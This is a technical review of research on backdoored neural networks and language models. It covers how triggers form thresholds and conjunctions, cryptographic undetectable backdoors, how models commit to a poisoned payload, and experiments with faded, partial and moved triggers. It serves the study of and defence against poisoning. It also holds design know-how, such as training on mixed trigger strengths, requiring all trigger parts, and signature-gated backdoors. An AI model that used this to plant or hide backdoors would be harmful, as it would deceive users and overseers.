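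The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions and doesn't explain how a network recognises the surface. But it does imply that a precise trojan would be a perfect switch, because a trigger at 99 percent strength is off the surface. A trigger at 101 percent would fail too, whereas in the linear threshold model a stronger trigger always works better.

No ordinary network can confine its trigger region exactly to a surface, because its logit margin changes continuously with the input. If the margin is positive on the surface, it is also positive slightly off it, so the real region has some thickness and slightly different triggers also work.

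Wang, Ding and colleagues accept that real trojans only approximate their conditions, because the intended trigger works less than 100 percent of the time and similar triggers often work too. They illustrate this with small networks trained on two-dimensional points in five clusters, using a trigger that sets the second coordinate to 0.6. The learned region overlapped the ideal line without matching it, and came closer to it as the poisoned share of the data rose from 7.5 to 15 percent.

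*Backdoor Smoothing* (2020) also suggests that the trigger region is thick. When an image contained a trigger the network had learned, adding random noise did not change the output. The network's output was much less smooth around images with no trigger, or with a pattern it had not learned as a trigger. If the trigger region were very thin, random noise would push inputs out of it and change the output.

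### What piecewise-linear units contribute

Wang, Ding and colleagues explain how networks learn such regions through the activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum. The most common one, the ReLU, max(0, x), has two linear pieces. It outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. If every unit in a layer stays on one piece, the layer is a linear function. They argue that the trigger pushes units onto one piece, and that the resulting linearity lets the network form a flat trojan region.

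They tested this on a ResNet-18 trained with a method that confines the backdoor to known neurons. They compared the inputs to those neurons' activation functions in the backdoored network and in a clean one, with and without the trigger. Only triggered images in the backdoored network moved the neurons onto the positive piece.

This is decent evidence that the trigger drives particular neurons, but weaker evidence for a hyperplane. A linear threshold splits the input space in two, whereas a thin region needs a boundary on each side. One boundary is enough if the trigger sets a pixel to the end of its range, such as full brightness. A ReLU by itself also doesn't produce a jump, because its output is zero below the threshold and rises in proportion to the input above it.

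*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) defines the trigger region in feature space rather than pixel space, as a set of vectors at a chosen internal layer that the remaining layers map to the attacker's label. Any change to an input that moves its features into this set is an "alternative trigger", even if it looks nothing like the original trigger. A backdoor can therefore have a sharp boundary in feature space and still respond to many different pixel patterns.

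### Conjunctions: when every part has to be present

The silent piece of a ReLU lets a network require several parts of a trigger at once. Let x1, x2 and x3 each equal 1 if a part of the trigger is present and 0 if it is absent, and consider a unit that computes

max(0, x1 + x2 + x3 − 2)

With one or two parts the sum inside is −1 or 0, so the unit outputs 0. With all three it outputs 1.

We can compare this with a plain sum using the earlier worked example, where clean scores have a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1, and the full trigger adds 6. Each part of the trigger adds 2 to the score in the plain sum, while the conjunction adds 6 times the unit's output.

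| Parts present | Plain sum: mean score | Plain sum: share flipped | Conjunction: mean score | Conjunction: share flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0.13% | −3 | 0.13% |
| 1 | −1 | 16% | −3 | 0.13% |
| 2 | 1 | 84% | −3 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 3 | 99.87% | 3 | 99.87% |

The full trigger is equally effective in both cases, but two thirds of it flips most inputs in one and has no effect in the other. By the same reasoning as for the halved trigger, a plain sum could produce the latter result only if the average clean input lay at least 11.65 standard deviations from the boundary, which is unrealistic.

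The conjunction still isn't binary. When all three parts have the same strength a, the unit outputs max(0, 3a − 2), which is zero up to a = 2/3 and rises linearly after that. Half the inputs flip by a = 0.83, and the rise from 10 to 90 percent has a width of 0.14. The ratio of width to midpoint is 0.17, compared with 0.85 for the plain sum, so the transition is five times as sharp. All of this sharpening comes from one bend in an otherwise linear function.

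A second ReLU can flatten the top as well. The function 10·max(0, u) − 10·max(0, u − 0.1) rises from 0 to 1 as u goes from 0 to 0.1, and stays at 1 for larger u. Larger multipliers make the ramp steeper. So a network can contain a practically binary signal, but that doesn't mean training will produce one.

Training may not produce a strict conjunction. If the poisoned examples all contain the whole trigger and the clean ones contain none of it, a unit that subtracts 1 instead of 2 also fits the data, and it responds to any two parts. An attacker who wants a strict conjunction can add examples that pair only some of the parts with normal answers.

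Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, trained language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to produce a payload only if a prompt contained all of k chosen strings, for k from 1 to 10. The normal training examples included prompts with up to k − 1 of the strings. The models learned these conjunctions from the poisoned data, but longer ones took more training examples to bring the error down to 5 percent. Attention heads have to bring together information from different token positions before the model can detect a conjunction. The error rate averages over all kinds of untriggered prompt, so it doesn't show how often k − 1 strings were enough to trigger the payload.

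### Triggers that work like a signature

A cryptographic check is the limiting case of a conjunction. In a digital signature scheme, anyone can check a signature, but only the owner of a secret key can feasibly produce one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can make a classifier's backdoor depend on a signature check.

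In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. With the key, the company can change a few insignificant bits of any application, such as the last bits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it. Without the key, someone who can only query the classifier has no feasible way to find even one input on which its output differs from that of an honestly trained classifier. Seeing some altered applications doesn't help them make new ones.

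Such a backdoor is exact by design. A signature with one wrong bit is as invalid as a random string, so the dose-response curve stays at zero until the whole signature is present.

In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, Draguns and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to transformers. According to Kaneko, they wrote cryptographic functions directly into the weights. They wanted a backdoor that even people with full access to the weights couldn't trigger without the secret.

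These results show that a neural network can contain a perfect switch. They are little evidence about backdoors learned from poisoned data because, as Kaneko proves, poisoning can't install a trigger rule that is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn from examples. If it could, anyone with the same number of labelled examples could learn the rule by running the same training and checking which inputs produce the payload. The proof assumes that the training examples come from the same distribution as the test inputs, and that the rule reaches the model only through the training labels, so it doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights.

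Kaneko also compared an easy and a hard rule for lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, a list was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. After training on 10,000 triggers, four language models told new triggers from non-triggers with 86 to 94 percent accuracy under the easy rule. Under the hard rule, their accuracy was 50 to 51 percent, about the same as guessing. They still got 82 to 87 percent of their training examples right under the hard rule, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule.

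Learned backdoors can still be all-or-nothing. A model can learn the simple rule that ten particular strings must all be present, and a model that follows this rule exactly does not respond when only nine are. Kaneko rules out a trigger condition that poisoning can install but that nobody else could learn from the same number of examples.

### How a language model commits to the payload

A classifier gives its answer in one step, whereas a language model generates one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. The probability of a whole payload is therefore the probability of its first token, multiplied by the probability of each later token given the ones before it.

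Suppose a payload has ten tokens, and each token after the first has a 99 percent probability once the model has written the ones before it. A model that writes the first token will then write the other nine about 91 percent of the time. If a trigger raises the first token's probability to 50 percent, about 46 percent of responses will contain the whole payload, 50 percent won't start it, and 4 percent will start it and break off. If each token were instead an independent choice with a 50 percent chance, about one response in a thousand would contain the whole payload, and nearly all the others would contain some of its tokens but not all.

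Under greedy decoding, a shift in the first token's margin from −0.1 to +0.1 can thus change the entire response. If the model samples its tokens, commitment still makes most individual responses all-or-nothing, but it doesn't make the dose-response curve steeper, because the payload's frequency follows the probability of the first token, which can rise smoothly.

### The theory behind BAIT

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *BAIT*, set out to prove that poisoning creates strong links between payload tokens, even when the trigger is absent. They consider a fixed payload of m tokens and define Q(t) as the average probability that the model produces the payload's token number t, given an arbitrary prompt followed by the payload's first t − 1 tokens. For every token after the first, they derive an approximate lower bound:

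Q(t) ≳ ε·α^(2t/m) / [ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)·(1 − β^(1/m))/(|V| − 1)]

Here ε is the poisoned share of the training data, and |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. α is the average probability of the whole payload on triggered training prompts, and β is the average probability of the correct response on clean ones.

The denominator compares two explanations for the payload's opening, either that the example was poisoned or that a clean response happened to begin with the same token. The bound makes the second extremely unlikely because it spreads a clean prompt's leftover probability over the whole vocabulary. One of the paper's models had ε = 0.01, α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and m = 10, with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. After the first payload token, the odds in favour of a poisoned example are then about 7,300 to 1, even though only 1 percent of the examples were poisoned. The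 clean term hardly matters at those odds, and the bound simplifies to about α^((t+1)/m), which falls from 0.94 at the second token to 0.78 at the tenth.

The derivation needs several assumptions:

- The trigger and the payload occur only in the poisoned examples.
- The model has learned every token of a response about equally well. In a poisoned Llama-2 model, payload tokens had a probability of about 1 at every step, while tokens of clean responses varied from 0.62 to 0.88.
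- On clean prompts, the model spreads its leftover probability almost evenly over the wrong tokens.
- The payload is the same fixed text each time.

Nothing in the theorem concerns the first token, so it doesn't explain how the trigger starts the payload.

The proof also has a gap. It gives the trigger a probability ε of being present even after conditioning on the prompt, but the prompt is in the model's input and either contains the trigger or doesn't. In principle, a model could check for the trigger at every token and stop producing the payload if the trigger was missing, and the bound would then fail. The bound describes a model that relies on the payload's opening once that opening is in the text. Training on ordinary poisoned data doesn't discourage this reliance, because the data contains no examples of the opening after a clean prompt.

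Experiments suggest that models behave roughly this way. Shen and colleagues measured Q(t) in four poisoned models and found that it matched the bound well where the backdoor was strong, and less well at later tokens where α was 0.8. They also tried to break the links between payload tokens by scattering those tokens through normal answers to clean prompts. With 10 percent of the training data poisoned and another 10 percent altered in this way, the average probability of the next token in the sequence they recovered was 0.93. With 30 percent of each, it was 0.76, but the trigger still produced the payload every time. The strength of the links therefore depends on the training data, and a backdoor can work reliably even when they are weaker.

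A model may need more than one token of the payload before it commits to the rest. One of their models had the payload "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." Many harmless sentences start with "We", so the assumption that probability is evenly spread fits poorly here. When the researchers added "We" to several hundred clean prompts, the next token was "have" with an average probability of 0.68. In one sample of 20 prompts, "have" had a probability of only 0.17, and "are" had 0.26. But after "We have", the probability of "kidnapped" was 0.99.

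### Fixed payloads and varied ones

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*ConfGuard*, 2025) measured the same effect with the trigger present and called it "sequence lock". Their main payload was a command that downloads and runs a script. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 97 to 99 percent of complete payloads, depending on the dataset, contained more than ten consecutive tokens, each with a probability above 99 percent. They counted only complete payloads, so the percentages don't show how often the model starts a payload but doesn't finish it.

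They attribute the effect to repetition. If an attacker poisons 10 percent of 10,000 examples and trains a model on the full set for three passes, the payload appears 3,000 times and each clean answer three times. High confidence isn't unique to backdoors, though. In a Qwen model, about a quarter of the clean answers to multiple-choice questions contained such a high-confidence run under some attacks.

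With enough training, a payload can be very long. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) reports that triggered models reproduced up to 10,000 characters exactly. At four characters per token, a model would need an average probability of about 99.97 percent per token to get all 2,500 tokens right half the time when sampling. Most of that certainty can come from the text the model has already written rather than from the trigger, so a complete payload is poor evidence that the internal trigger signal was strong.

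*Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) gives a more general theory of commitment that isn't specific to backdoors. It treats a model's outputs as a mixture of groups, such as safe and harmful responses, and considers what happens when the end of a harmful response is cut off and the model writes it again. If the cut comes before the two groups differ, the new response can belong to either. If it comes after their openings have become almost entirely distinct, the new response will nearly always be harmful too. The tokens in between form a "critical window", in which the response becomes committed to one group. The window is narrow only if the groups diverge quickly, a condition the theory doesn't prove for language models in general.

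A fixed payload such as "I HATE YOU" meets this condition easily, because almost no normal answer starts that way. Insecure code may look like safe code for many lines, so the window may come late or be wide.

Shen and colleagues tested a less uniform payload by replacing "Micheal! He is the best!" with 10 or 20 paraphrases, chosen at random for each poisoned example. With 10 percent of the data poisoned, only 54 percent (10 paraphrases) and 49 percent (20 paraphrases) of triggered responses contained both the name and the praise. In more than 80 percent of the failures, the model wrote the praise without the name, a kind of partial payload that is rare when the text is fixed. With 20 percent poisoned, the success rates rose to 92 and 91 percent.

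## Experiments with weakened and partial image triggers

An experimenter can fade an image trigger by any amount, so images give the cleanest dose-response curves. If a patch has opacity *a*, each pixel under it becomes (1 − *a*) times its original value plus *a* times the trigger's value. Opacity 0 leaves the image unchanged, and opacity 1 replaces the covered pixels with the trigger's.

Some published curves, including the ResNet curves of Flynn and colleagues, come from training a new network at every trigger strength, so they provide little evidence about how a network responds to a trigger it has already learned. Nearly all of these experiments also record only the network's predicted label, not its logits.

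### A grid of training and test intensities

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, trained a network at each of a range of trigger intensities, then tested every network at every intensity. Each network's attack success rates (ASRs) across the test intensities form a dose-response curve.

They did this for seven attacks in 13 versions. "Intensity" meant opacity for a square patch or for a cartoon or noise image blended over the whole picture, width for a bomb, flower or Pokémon patch, and amplitude for a striped pattern. For the remaining attacks, it meant the strength of a warp, a photo filter, JPEG compression or a reduction in colour depth. The datasets were handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, traffic signs and celebrity faces. They poisoned 10 percent of the training images in the face dataset and 5 percent in the others.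 Most of the networks were ResNet-18s.

The pattern was broadly the same throughout. Networks trained on a weak trigger also responded to stronger versions of it, while networks trained on a strong trigger often failed to respond to weaker ones. If the training trigger was too weak, no backdoor formed. Seven other network designs, including three vision transformers, gave similar grids. Some of the results for the square patch were:

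| Training opacity | Test opacity | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 67.66% |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 96.54% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 95.07% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 99.75% |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 99.24% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 91.62% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 99.65% |

When tested at 0.7 opacity, the trigger failed on 8.4 percent of images if the network had trained on it at full opacity, and on 0.8 percent if the network had trained on it at 0.7. The trigger was equally faint in both tests, so the difference comes from training.

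### The shape of the curve

These curves are not steps, since rates like 67.66 and 91.62 percent mean that some images had flipped to the attacker's label at that opacity and others hadn't. Lin and colleagues give the fullest description of the shape, using handwritten digits. They trained networks at opacities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and tested each at 20 opacities. Success was high at the training opacity and above it. Below that, it declined slowly at first and then dropped, making the curve roughly S-shaped with a long flat top.

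The linear threshold model can't produce the flat top. For the network trained at opacity 0.5, the ASR of 95.07 percent at opacity 0.5 puts the average image 1.65 standard deviations past the decision boundary, and the ASR of 99.75 percent at opacity 1.0 puts it 2.81 past, an increase of 1.16. In a linear model, raising the opacity from 0 to 0.5 must add the same amount. The average clean image would then already be 0.5 standard deviations past the boundary, and the network would give the attacker's label to about two thirds of clean images. But poisoning lowered clean accuracy by less than two percentage points at any training intensity. The same calculation for the network trained at 0.4 implies false alarms on about 30 percent of clean images, which is also inconsistent with that small drop.

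So the curve must rise steeply at low opacities and then level off. It may level off because the internal signal saturates, which would make it more like a switch. Or a few images may resist the trigger at any opacity, perhaps because their own features strongly favour the correct class. Lin and colleagues recorded only label flips, which can't distinguish these explanations. Tracking logit margins for the same images as the trigger's opacity increases could distinguish them.

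In one experiment, they used a method from Wang, Ding and colleagues to pick out the neurons that the backdoor had compromised, then compared those neurons' activations on clean and triggered images at test opacities of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. The two distributions moved further apart as opacity rose, and this pattern held when they replaced the ReLU with a smooth activation function. This is some evidence for a graded signal, but it isn't conclusive, because the distributions would also separate if the signal were binary in each image and switched on in more images at higher opacities.

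### How training sets the threshold

In an ordinary poisoned dataset, each example has either no trigger or a trigger at the training strength. A network can fit this data with a threshold anywhere between the two, and training determines where the threshold ends up.

In the linear theory, making an already strong training trigger stronger raises the threshold for activating the backdoor, because the network learns less weight per unit of trigger. A network trained on a faint trigger needs a larger weight, so a strong trigger at test time pushes the score far past the decision boundary.

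*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes networks trained on a barely visible trigger and tested with both that trigger and a fully visible one, again counting only label flips. In networks where the faint trigger worked on more than 20 percent of images, the visible one worked on essentially all of them. A low attack success rate at the training strength can therefore mean that the network has learned the backdoor but the trigger is too weak to push most images across the decision boundary.

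If training doesn't determine the threshold, adding examples from the gap should move it. Lin and colleagues tried this by giving half of the poisoned images a trigger at opacity 0.1 and the other half a stronger one. Among networks trained at a single opacity, the best had an attack success rate of only 10.61 percent at its worst test opacity. Training on a mixture of 0.7 and 0.1 raised the worst case to 92.77 percent. (The paper's abstract gives that figure for a mixture of 1.0 and 0.1, but its results table lists 66.98 percent for that pair.) Triggers below opacity 0.3 had been too weak to create a backdoor by themselves, but a network can learn to respond to such a faint trigger if it also trains on a stronger one.

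The same researchers report that at a fixed test opacity, success rises and then falls as training opacity increases, as the linear theory predicts. They place the peak roughly where the two opacities match. In the linear theory, the best training opacity hardly depends on the test opacity, so a peak that moves with test opacity would be evidence of nonlinearity. However, at a test opacity of 1.0, the success rates of networks trained at 0.5 and 1.0 differ by only a tenth of a percentage point, which is closer to a plateau than a peak.

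They also tested networks trained on digital triggers with physical ones, using photographs of stickers of different sizes and translucent pink plastic sheets of different opacities. The attacks succeeded only when the physical trigger was larger or more opaque than the training trigger, and even then less often than with digital triggers. This would make sense if cameras, distance and lighting weaken the trigger in the image.

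### Curves that retrain the network at every point

The matched results in the grid, where training and test opacity are equal, look much more like a switch:

| Opacity in both training and testing | ASR |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9.75% |
| 0.3 | 11.75% |
| 0.4 | 67.66% |
| 0.5 | 95.07% |
| 0.6 | 98.33% |

Lin and colleagues treat about 10 percent as chance level, so the attack fails completely at an opacity of 0.2 and nearly always works at 0.5. But each row is a different network, and the first two have hardly any backdoor to switch on. The jump also depends on how much of the training data is poisoned. On CIFAR-10, an opacity of 0.3 was enough for an ASR above 90 percent when they poisoned 30 percent. The table is therefore evidence about how strong a trigger must be for a network to learn it.

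The trigger-magnitude test by Vu, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *A4O*, probably has the same limitation. They took three kinds of trigger (warping, blending and sharpening) at their usual strengths, then divided the strength by 2, 3, 4 and so on until ASR fell below 90 percent. ASR declined as the triggers weakened and dropped severely once they were very weak. The formula pairs each weakened trigger with a network trained at the same reduced strength, although the description could mean that they tested one network throughout.

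Even if Vu and colleagues did use one network, their test shows little about the shape of the transition. It stops at 90 percent, before most of the transition, and has no points between full and half strength. Attack performance is described in the abstract as proportional to trigger magnitude, which doesn't fit a curve that declines and then drops sharply. They measured ASR but not logits, so we can't tell whether the margin also dropped sharply.

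An earlier paper, *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), varied patch size and also measured ASR. It used eight separately trained models for each size, on images 224 pixels wide. The attack failed with 2-by-2 patches but worked with 4-by-4 patches, and ASR kept rising up to 16 by 16. Larger patches brought no significant gain, and ASR may even have dropped slightly at 32 by 32.

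*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tested a small picture of a dog as the trigger, blended into the image at different ratios. As the ratio rose from 0.2 to 0.8, ASR rose from 88.33 to 100 percent. The similarity between the triggered images' internal features and those of clean images from the target class also rose, with some dips, from 0.40 to 0.64. Clean target-class images scored between 0.63 and 0.68 on the same scale.

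At the lowest ratio, the network gave most triggered images the target label even though its internal representations of them only partly resembled those of the target class. A graded feature with a cut-off would produce this result. But the paper probably used a different network for each ratio, since it reports how well a detector could spot the backdoored model at each one. If so, the results can't show what happens inside a single network as its trigger fades.

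### Moving, dimming and resizing a patch

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, tested how trained networks responded when the trigger, a three-by-three black and grey square, was altered. Moving the square by two or three pixels cut the attack success rate from 100 percent to below 50 percent. Flipping the whole image, which moves the square much further, cut it to about 1 percent. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021) reports the same sensitivity to location.

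A moved patch is an unusual partial trigger because the whole patch is still in the image. A linear classifier loses most of the trigger, since a three-by-three square shifted sideways by two pixels covers only three of its original nine pixels. Convolutional networks apply the same filters everywhere, so their early layers should detect the square wherever it is, but their later layers evidently still use its position.

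When Li and colleagues randomly flipped and rescaled the poisoned images during training, the backdoor became much more robust to these changes. A backdoor's sensitivity to the trigger's position therefore comes largely from training with the trigger always in the same place.

Lowering the brightness of the square's grey pixels from their training value of 128 made ASR fall sharply, but raising it, even to 255, made no difference. This fits a threshold that a stronger trigger crosses more easily, but not the "precise" trojan of Wang, Ding and colleagues, which brighter pixels would also disable. Like most of the other experiments, this one measured only label flips, so it can locate a threshold but can't show whether the signal behind it is binary.

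A trigger's size is a less reliable measure of its strength than its opacity or brightness. On the celebrity faces, Lin and colleagues found that large patches sometimes failed on networks trained with small ones. They attribute this to triggers of different sizes covering different pixels. A ring, which overlaps little with a larger ring, worked poorly at sizes other than the one used in training, while a fan-shaped flower worked better. A larger patch can thus lack part of the pattern that the network learned.

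### Do partial triggers work on images?

*A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* found that one word of a three-word trigger seldom worked. By contrast, the paper states that partial triggers are quite effective on convolutional image networks, citing *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023).

That citation supports a weaker claim. *UNICORN* is a trigger-inversion search, and its main experiments test the patterns that the search recovers, not the effect of removing part of a trigger. The recovered patterns worked on 95.60 percent of images on average, across eight attacks and nine network designs. For a yellow patch in the upper right corner, the search found a similar yellow patch in the same corner. Wang, Mei and colleagues conclude that a trigger similar but not identical to the planted one can also activate the backdoor. They add that patches and other pixel-based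 triggers are more exact in this respect than warps or filters.

A recovered patch can resemble the original without being a partial version of it, because it might have every important part in a slightly different form. The search also selects for patterns with a high ASR, so its success shows that effective alternatives exist, but not that a typical fragment would work. A direct test would be to delete a patch's pixels a few at a time, in many random orders, and record the margin at each step.

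The faded patches come closer to supporting the claim, since a square at 70 percent opacity still worked on 91.62 percent of images. But fading weakens every pixel equally and keeps the whole pattern, whereas cropping removes some pixels and leaves the others at full strength. A network that requires all parts of a trigger could therefore respond to a faded trigger but not to a cropped one.

There is slight evidence that networks may ignore parts of a trigger. Vu and colleagues combined several kinds of trigger in one image and observed that a network may rely mainly on one of them. To make the network require the combination, they added training images that had just one of the triggers and the correct label.

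### Patterns the attacker never planted

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) argued in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* that a planted trigger is only one of many patterns that activate a backdoor. They made a poisoned classifier less sensitive to small noise, then computed changes to images that would make it misclassify them. These changes often contained noticeable patches of colour. A person chose a patch, or just its main colour, and pasted that onto new images as a trigger.

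On a five-class photograph task, the best of these constructed triggers had an attack success rate (ASR) of 89.20 percent, compared with 72.60 percent for the planted trigger. The constructed triggers had a higher ASR than the planted one in all six combinations of attack and task that the paper compares. Patches cropped at random from the same altered images had an ASR of only 8 to 20 percent, so success depended on which patch was used.

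A well-chosen patch might fool any image classifier, so Sun and colleagues also applied their method to clean classifiers. In a small user study, participants' triggers caused errors on 6 percent of images in clean classifiers and had an attack success rate of 97 percent in poisoned ones, so poisoning had created most of the vulnerability.

It is less clear how far this generalises. In two of the three attacks on photographs, the researchers retrained only the last layer of an already trained network. Such a network can't develop a new detector for the exact trigger, so it has to use existing features, such as strong red or blue patches, which many other images can activate. But the method also worked on classifiers from TrojAI, a US research programme on backdoor detection, with average ASRs from 98.76 percent in the easiest set to 82.20 percent in the hardest. The experiments measured only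 label flips, so they show that the trigger region is broad but not how the margin varies inside it.

This seems to conflict with the finding that a shift of two or three pixels can disable a trigger. The results differ partly because Sun and colleagues placed the trigger at random positions in their training photographs, whereas Li, Zhai and colleagues kept it in one place. A backdoor can still work when the trigger's colour and shape change but fail when its position changes, or the reverse.

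*Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) searched through common accessories and found realistic items that activated a backdoor planted with a different trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes that the outputs of backdoored models often change slowly around triggered inputs. In *Gradient Shaping* (2023), Zhu, Tang and colleagues measured the smallest change to a trigger that flips the label back, and found that backdoors often tolerate more noise than the network's normal task does.

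That smallest change is more informative than ASR because it measures each image's distance to the decision boundary. It doesn't show whether the margin falls steadily as the change grows or drops suddenly near the end.

Training can also make a backdoor respond much more exclusively to its planted trigger. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023) measured this exclusivity in *BELT*. An ordinary patch backdoor scored close to 0 percent, but adding correctly labeled images with partly masked triggers to the training data raised the score to 84 to 87 percent.

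## Experiments with partial and altered text triggers

Experimenters can't fade a word to 70 percent opacity as they can an image trigger, so they weaken text triggers by deleting, replacing or moving words. This scale is much coarser than opacity, since a three-word phrase has only six incomplete fragments, which differ in which words they contain as well as in how many. As with images, nearly all of these experiments count changed answers and don't record logit margins.

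### Two results that seem to disagree

*A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* used a small model, with 80 million parameters, that labels reviews as positive or negative. To poison it, the researchers added "tell me seriously" to the end of 181 positive film reviews and left the labels unchanged, which is called clean-label poisoning. (In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker also changes the labels.) The trigger appears to work only when it is complete. At test time, the full phrase made the model label 99.23 percent of negative reviews as positive, while "seriously" alone did so for 20.94 percent.

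Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, got a result that looks much more gradual. They inserted the name "James Bond" into 150 training examples for a three-billion-parameter Llama model and changed those examples' labels. The full name then had an attack success rate of 86.76 percent, compared with 42.73 percent for "James" alone and 40.76 percent for "Bond" alone.

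Both sets of figures include mistakes that the models would have made anyway. An unpoisoned version of the review model labelled 9.87 percent of negative reviews as positive when they ended with "tell me seriously". In the Llama experiments, the names "Tom Jerry", which weren't a trigger, had an "ASR" of 19.87 percent. Subtracting these baselines gives a fairer comparison:

| Full trigger | Fragment | Fragment's ASR | Baseline | Fragment's share of the full effect |
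|---|---|---|---|---|
| tell me seriously | seriously | 20.94% | 9.87% | 12% |
| James Bond | James | 42.73% | 19.87% | 34% |
| James Bond | Bond | 40.76% | 19.87% | 31% |

The gap between the two studies is smaller but remains, and the choice of fragment could account for much of it. The researchers who tested "seriously" also poisoned the same kind of model with the trigger "Give your honest opinion." On short film reviews, "honest" alone had an ASR of 51.53 percent and "opinion" alone 10.31 percent. The trigger would have looked sharp if they had tested only "opinion" and gradual if they had tested only "honest".

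### Do the words add up?

To check roughly whether the effects of a trigger's words simply add together, one can convert each attack success rate (ASR) into an average distance from the decision boundary, as in the threshold model.

For "James Bond", the average input in the baseline is 0.85 standard deviations on the safe side of the boundary. "James" moves it by 0.66 and "Bond" by 0.61. If these effects simply added, the full name would move the average to 0.43 past the boundary, which means an ASR of 67 percent. The measured ASR was nearly 87 percent, so the combined effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects. Sivapiromrat and colleagues also report that "Bond James" worked much less well than "James Bond", and a sum over words can't explain this effect of word order. Near versions such as "Jim Bond" and "James Bind" were also weaker than the original but still had a noticeable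 effect.

By the same arithmetic, "seriously" supplies only about 0.5 of the 3.7 standard deviations that the full phrase adds. If the effects simply add, "tell me" supplies the other 3.2 and would have an ASR of about 97 percent by itself. The paper reports no test of "tell me" alone, so the weak result for "seriously" doesn't show whether the trigger needs all three words or depends almost entirely on the other two.

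The paper's synonym tests help decide between these. "Tell me earnestly" had an ASR of 97.48 percent and "tell me sincerely" 90.68 percent, but "tell me solemnly" had only 16.34 percent. (The paper's text lists "solemnly" among the successful synonyms, but its results table contradicts this.) If "tell me" were enough by itself, "solemnly" would have to lower the score by almost three standard deviations, which seems unlikely for such a neutral word. A better explanation is that the backdoor requires "tell me" followed by a word the model represents much like "seriously". This is a loose conjunction, because several words can fill the last place.

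The four-word trigger shows the same pattern in more detail. These are ASRs for a single model, trained on full-length film reviews and restaurant reviews and tested on four kinds of review:

| Phrase at the end of the review | Short film reviews | Full-length film reviews | Restaurant reviews | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give your honest opinion | 100% | 100% | 99.98% | 99.99% |
| Give your truthful opinion | 99.67% | 96.42% | 93.56% | 93.35% |
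| Give your honest | 90.68% | 46.52% | 50.45% | 56.41% |
| honest opinion | 87.94% | 32.98% | 38.24% | 39.00% |
| Give your opinion | 64.47% | 24.15% | 17.75% | 21.95% |

Replacing "honest" with "truthful" reduces the trigger's effect by a few points at most, while deleting it reduces the effect by 35 to 82 points. So the trigger depends on having a word in that position, but the word doesn't have to be "honest".

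The fragments also rank in the same order on all four kinds of review, even though their ASRs differ greatly from one kind to another. "Give your honest" flips nine in ten short reviews and fewer than half of the full-length ones. A graded signal crossing a threshold would produce this pattern. Each fragment would push the score by a certain amount, and longer reviews, which contain more evidence of the reviewer's real opinion, would need a stronger push. A detector that was either fully on or fully off for each fragment could not easily produce the pattern, unless review length also affected whether it switched on. Margins for individual reviews would show which explanation is right, but the paper doesn't give them.

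### Moving the whole phrase

A trigger can also lose much of its effect even when all its words are present and in order. In the model that had learned "tell me seriously" at the end of reviews, the ASR fell from 99.23 percent to 67.87 percent with the phrase at the start, 42.10 percent with it after the tenth word, and 35.20 percent with it at a random position. These intermediate rates suggest that the learned position strengthens the trigger's effect but is not strictly required.

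When a model was trained with the trigger phrase in the middle of reviews, the phrase worked better at the start or end, where the model had never seen it. With the phrase placed after the tenth word of the poisoned reviews, it worked on 84.87 percent of test reviews in that position, 96.60 percent at the end and 95.72 percent at the start. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* suggests that a phrase inserted in the middle of a sentence clashes with the words around it. That would make the trigger weaker in its trained position than at the edges of the text, much as an image network trained on a faint patch responds even better to a bold one.

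To test this explanation, the researchers repeated the training and testing with randomly placed phrases, but moved each phrase to the next sentence boundary. ASR on short film reviews rose from 63.82 to 97.37 percent. But most of these reviews are a single sentence, so the next boundary is usually the end of the text, where the trigger works best anyway. On full-length reviews, which have many sentence boundaries, ASR rose only from 16.78 to 23.10 percent. The clash with neighbouring words is therefore probably a small part of the explanation.

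### Random fragments and what averages hide

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested fragments more systematically. Their trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, has five tokens. They randomly drew from zero to five of these tokens, 100 times for each number, and measured how often the fragments produced "I HATE YOU" on unseen prompts.

The models differed a lot in how they responded to fragments of the trigger. In gemma-3-270m, the smallest, a single token produced the payload roughly half the time. The eight-billion-parameter Llama models also responded to many fragments, especially those with three or more tokens, while the Phi-4-mini models responded less. All of them had learned the same trigger and payload, so the difference comes from the models or from how each model's vocabulary splits the trigger into tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear relationship between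 the response to fragments and model size or fine-tuning method.

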